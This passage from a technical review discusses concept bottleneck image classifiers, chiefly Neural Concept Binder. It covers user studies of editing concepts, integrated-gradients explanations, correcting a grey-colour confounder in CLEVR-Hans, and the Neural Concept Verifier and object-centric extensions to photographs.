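The more worrying finding for NCB is that people's edits in the skin study generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not weigh concepts as people do. Similarly, an NCB user might revise the colour concepts to match human categories and find that the classifier depends on a distinction the user thought pointless.

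*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger project that found benefits only under certain conditions. It included two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people identified fraudulent emails, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. Participants worked without help, saw only the model's answer, saw both its answer and its concepts, or saw both and could change the concepts. In every version with help, the model was right on eight of the ten items.

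In the email study, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81%, and seeing the concepts raised it to 83%. Being able to change the concepts did not raise it further, and the differences between the three kinds of help were not significant. The concepts were most useful on emails the model got wrong, where people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

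Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that concept models, and especially the option to change concepts, improved accuracy when the task seemed hard, the concepts were easy to identify and people used the controls. NCB's concepts could be easy to identify when they represent colours or shapes, but hardly when they come from an ambiguous cluster. The studies used only six concepts to limit mental effort. An NCB model for CLEVR can have hundreds, although a user would review them once rather than for every decision.

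Stammer and two other members of the NCB team later helped write *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models. It concludes that "systematic evaluation with real users is still scarce". Many existing user studies test whether concept names make sense to people, not whether people can use the concepts to make decisions or fix a model. Papers that present debugging as evidence that explanations are useful often simulate the user. The review classes NCB as a method in which people give the discovered concepts their meaning. That describes the design accurately, but nobody has yet reported how well people assign these meanings.

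## Explaining and correcting a classifier built on the concepts

A decision tree was enough for the Sudoku puzzles, and a person can read its tests one by one. A neural network can learn more complicated rules from the same symbols, but people can't tell what those rules are by looking at its weights. For this reason, *Neural Concept Binder* also tests whether people can explain and correct a network that classifies images from NCB's symbols. The method comes from *Right for the Right Concept*, where the concepts were learned from labels.

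### Teaching a classifier to ignore grey

For that paper, Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans, a collection of CLEVR scenes whose class depends on the objects in them. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes. Class 1 is the earlier example of a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images but can be any colour in the test images. Class 2 has a similar confounder involving material, and class 3 has none.

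An ordinary image network scored 99.55% on the validation images and 70.34% on the test images. Stammer and colleagues first tried to correct it by training it to make its heat maps match outlines of the relevant objects. The heat maps improved, but test accuracy rose only to 70.77%.

Their alternative uses two networks. The first, which had already learned CLEVR's properties from labels, turns the image into a table with a row for each object and a column for each property value, such as "grey" or "cube". The second predicts the class from this table. It is a set transformer, a network that uses attention to relate the rows to one another, and its output doesn't depend on their order.

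A method called integrated gradients then scores how much each entry in the table contributed to the prediction:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(z)=(z_j-\tilde z_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g(\tilde z+\alpha(z-\tilde z))}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here $z$ is the table, $z_j$ is one of its entries, $\tilde z$ is a baseline table of zeros, and $g$ is the network's output for the class being explained. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the real table, and the integral averages how strongly the output responds to entry $j$ along the way.

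Suppose a toy classifier multiplies the entries for "grey" and "large", so that its output is 1 only if both are 1. At each point along the path, both entries equal $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for "grey" is the value of "large", which is also $\alpha$. This gradient averages 0.5 over the path, so "grey" scores 0.5, and "large" scores the same by the same reasoning. An entry of zero always scores zero because it does not differ from the baseline, so the method can't identify the absence of a property as a reason.

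In the main experiment, a simulated user who knew the true class rules marked every entry that should matter. Stammer and colleagues added a penalty for the difference between these marks and the network's explanation:

$$L_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\left(A_{id}-\hat e_{id}\right)^2$$

$N$ is the number of images, $A_{id}$ is 1 if the user marked entry $d$ of image $i$, $\hat e_{id}$ is the entry's importance in the explanation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Average test accuracy over five seeds rose from 81.71% to 91.31%, a far larger gain than the outlines produced, but the user had to supply the complete rule for each class.

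A second experiment tested a much smaller piece of advice, that grey should never matter in any image. In this case the user marks what is irrelevant, and the penalty is

$$L_{\text{irrelevant}}=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\left(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{ik}\right)^2$$

where $\hat y_{ik}$ is the predicted probability that image $i$ belongs to class $k$. This is the gradient penalty from the leaf study, applied to entries in the table instead of regions of an image.

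This single rule raised test accuracy on class 1, the class it was meant to correct, from 52.98% to 83.59%. But accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%.

### Reading the classifier's reasons

NCB produces a similar table without labels. Each object becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a one for the concept it has in each block, and a set transformer classifies the rows. When the training and test images had the same confounders, accuracy was above 95%, about the same as with concepts learned from labels. But NCB's columns have no names, so a person has to inspect the concepts to interpret the scores.

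The NCB team tried this with one model and a simplified CLEVR-Hans3 in which each class rule describes a single object. In this version, grey is a legitimate part of the rule for class 1. For each class, the team summed the positive integrated-gradients scores over its images, normalised the totals within each block and kept the concepts that scored above 0.25. They then inspected those concepts to work out what each one meant.

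| True rule | Meanings of the important concepts | Overall reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube | grey; red or grey; large; grey; grey | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | cube; small; small; small; small | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

Each reading misses one property of the true rule: the cube's shape in class 1, the metal in class 2 and the sphere's size in class 3.

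The classifier may not have needed these properties, since it only had to tell three classes apart. Neither a small cube nor a blue sphere is large and grey, so "large and grey" is enough to identify class 1 when the defining object is alone in the image. If other objects were present, a large grey cylinder could appear in an image of any class, so the classifier would also need to use shape.

Alternatively, the classifier may have used the missing properties, but the summary left them out. If the normalised scores in a block add up to 1, a property spread evenly over five concepts scores only 0.2 on each, which is below the threshold. A direct test would be to change the cube to a cylinder of the same colour and size and see whether the classifier still chose class 1. The paper reports no such test, so for now the readings are best treated as partial lists of what influenced the classifier.

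Grey is spread over four concepts, each in a different block, and one of them also covers red objects. That concept's block, H, also supplies a "small" concept for class 2 and a "blue" one for class 3, so it mixes colour with size. A user who inspected only one colour block would miss most of the concepts that represent grey.

### Removing grey from the input

The correction experiment again used grey as a confounder. The large cubes in class 1 were all grey in the training images but could be any colour in the test images. The uncorrected classifier scored 99.22% on confounded validation images and 79.29% on the unconfounded test images.

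The team compared two corrections, both based on simulated feedback about which concepts stood for grey. The first applied XIL to the classifier's explanations and penalized the classifier for relying on the marked concepts. The second set those concepts to zero wherever they occurred and retrained the classifier on the altered symbols. XIL substantially improved test accuracy, and setting the concepts to zero improved it more. The paper shows the corrected accuracies only in a bar chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gains.

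It makes sense that the simpler method did better. Setting the concepts to zero removes the signal before training starts, whereas a penalty has to counteract the main training objective, which still rewards the classifier for using grey. Setting them to zero also avoids the penalty's extra computation.

Setting the grey concept to zero leaves grey objects without a colour symbol, whereas deleting grey from the retrieval corpus would give each of them another symbol. If every other colour still has a symbol, a classifier could in principle learn to identify grey objects by the missing one. Integrated gradients would not reveal this directly, since entries of zero score zero. The improved test accuracy suggests that the missing symbol did much less harm than the original symbols, but the classifier may still rely partly on grey.

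The experiment used one model and classes defined by single objects, so it provides little evidence of how reliably the method works. It also didn't test whether users can recognise the confounder, which is the hardest part for a real user. An explanation can show that the classifier relies on grey, but only someone who knows that large cubes come in other colours can tell that it shouldn't. The user must then find every concept that encodes grey, because the classifier can keep using any that remain. Grey was a single named column in *Right for the Right Concept*, but NCB spreads it across several unnamed ones. One of these concepts covers both red and grey, so removing it also removes information about red objects.

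### Limiting what the classifier can see

A scene with ten objects and 16 blocks per object has 160 symbols, and integrated gradients only estimates which of them mattered after the classifier has made its prediction. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the classifier to a few concepts before it predicts. Stammer, Steinmann and Kersting are among the co-authors.

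The Neural Concept Verifier (NCV) trains three networks together. Merlin selects a small set of concepts that should help identify the right class, and Morgana selects a set that should lead to a wrong answer. Arthur, the classifier, receives only the selected concepts, without any indication of which network selected them. It can name a class or decline to answer. Its training loss is

$$L_A=(1-\gamma)L_M+\gamma L_{\widehat M}$$

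where $L_M$ measures its errors on Merlin's selections, $L_{\widehat M}$ measures its errors on Morgana's, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop an arbitrary code in which, for example, selecting a yellow sphere signals class 1. Morgana makes such codes risky because it can select the same sphere in an image of another class.

After training, only Merlin and Arthur are needed. Completeness is Arthur's accuracy when given Merlin's selections, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids naming a wrong class when given Morgana's. High scores on both are evidence that the selected concepts indicate the class. The method also has a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on two quantities that cannot in general be estimated from data, and Turan and colleagues treat it as motivation and do not measure it.

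For CLEVR-Hans, NCV uses a fixed, pretrained NCB and lets Merlin select 12 concepts per image. On CLEVR-Hans3 without confounders, its accuracy was 98.92%, compared with 98.13% for an unrestricted neural classifier given NCB's concepts and 95.44% for a linear one. The 12-concept limit therefore did not reduce accuracy, and soundness was 100%. The concepts have no names, however, so a person must still inspect them to understand what they represent.

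Turan and colleagues also trained on confounded images mixed with different shares of clean ones, in which the confounders were absent. The table gives accuracy on the clean test images of CLEVR-Hans3, in per cent:

| Clean share of training and validation images | Linear classifier | Neural classifier | NCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.54 | 95.04 | 94.21 |
| 1% | 91.03 | 94.84 | 97.11 |
| 5% | 93.34 | 96.13 | 98.88 |
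| 20% | 93.46 | 98.09 | 98.82 |

With no clean images, NCV was slightly less accurate than the neural classifier on CLEVR-Hans3, although the paper's text says it had the highest test accuracy in every setting. On CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes, NCV led by 92.23% to 90.69%. It also led on CLEVR-Hans3 once 1% of the images (105) were clean.

NCV seems good at learning from a few counterexamples, but someone has to provide them, which correcting a concept was supposed to make unnecessary. NCV keeps NCB's label-free concepts, and its design doesn't prevent users from editing the underlying corpus, but these experiments used clean images, not edits.

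### Moving to photographs

Later systems that handle photographs mostly take their concepts from large pretrained models. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, a CVPR 2026 paper, builds on vision-language models and expresses concepts as programs. For photographs, NCV uses CLIP instead of NCB. CLIP encodes images and text in a shared space, so NCV can compare each photograph with a fixed vocabulary taken from image captions. Merlin then selects 32 of the resulting concepts.

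This version of NCV scored 83.32% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. A linear classifier on CLIP-based concepts scored 75.42%, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 81.45%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, NCV scored 67.04%, below the linear classifier (68.59%) and ResNet-50 (76.01%). NCV and the linear classifier are not quite equivalent in their inputs, because NCV starts from CLIP's full set of similarity scores, while the linear classifier uses a reduced set produced by another method.

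CLIP's concepts have names, but these come from text that people wrote, which is a form of supervision even if the user supplies no labels. Turan and colleagues also cite evidence that such concepts can differ from what experts mean by the same words, even when the classifier performs well. CLIP stores no corpus of examples for each word, so a user cannot correct a word's meaning by moving a few entries, as they could in NCB.

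NCV's CLIP concepts also describe the whole image rather than individual objects. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) restores some of the object-level structure. A pretrained detector proposes boxes that may contain objects, and a filter removes those that are too small, too large, too uncertain or too similar to a better box. A pretrained concept model then describes the whole image and a crop of each remaining box. The system combines these descriptions and passes them to a linear classifier, the only part that needs training.

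The method of combining descriptions of the image and its crops affects what the classifier can learn. Suppose the concept "dog" scores 0.4 for the whole image, 0.6 and 0.5 for two crops, and zero for the rest. The maximum is 0.6, which could also come from an image with one dog. The sum is 1.5, and the number of non-zero scores is 3, including the whole image. All three methods discard information about which concepts belong together, so a red car beside a blue bus can look the same as a blue car beside a red bus. Placing the descriptions side by side preserves that information, but the classifier's input grows with every additional object. NCB keeps each object's symbols in a separate slot.

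The paper introduces COCOLogic to test such systems. It is a set of photographs sorted into ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets" and "Animal Meets Traffic", by logical rules about the objects in them. The object-based system outperformed traditional concept bottleneck models across the paper's benchmarks. Turan and colleagues' results on COCOLogic suggest that more flexible classifiers also help. Using concepts from whole images, their linear classifier scored 58.84%, a neural one 70.09% and NCV 75.42%.

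*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* needs no object or concept labels from the user, but its detectors include Mask R-CNN, which was trained on labelled examples to find objects. The linear classifier is easy to inspect because each concept has a weight for each class, and a user could remove an unwanted concept by setting its weights to zero. Changing what a concept covers is harder, because the pretrained model determines that.
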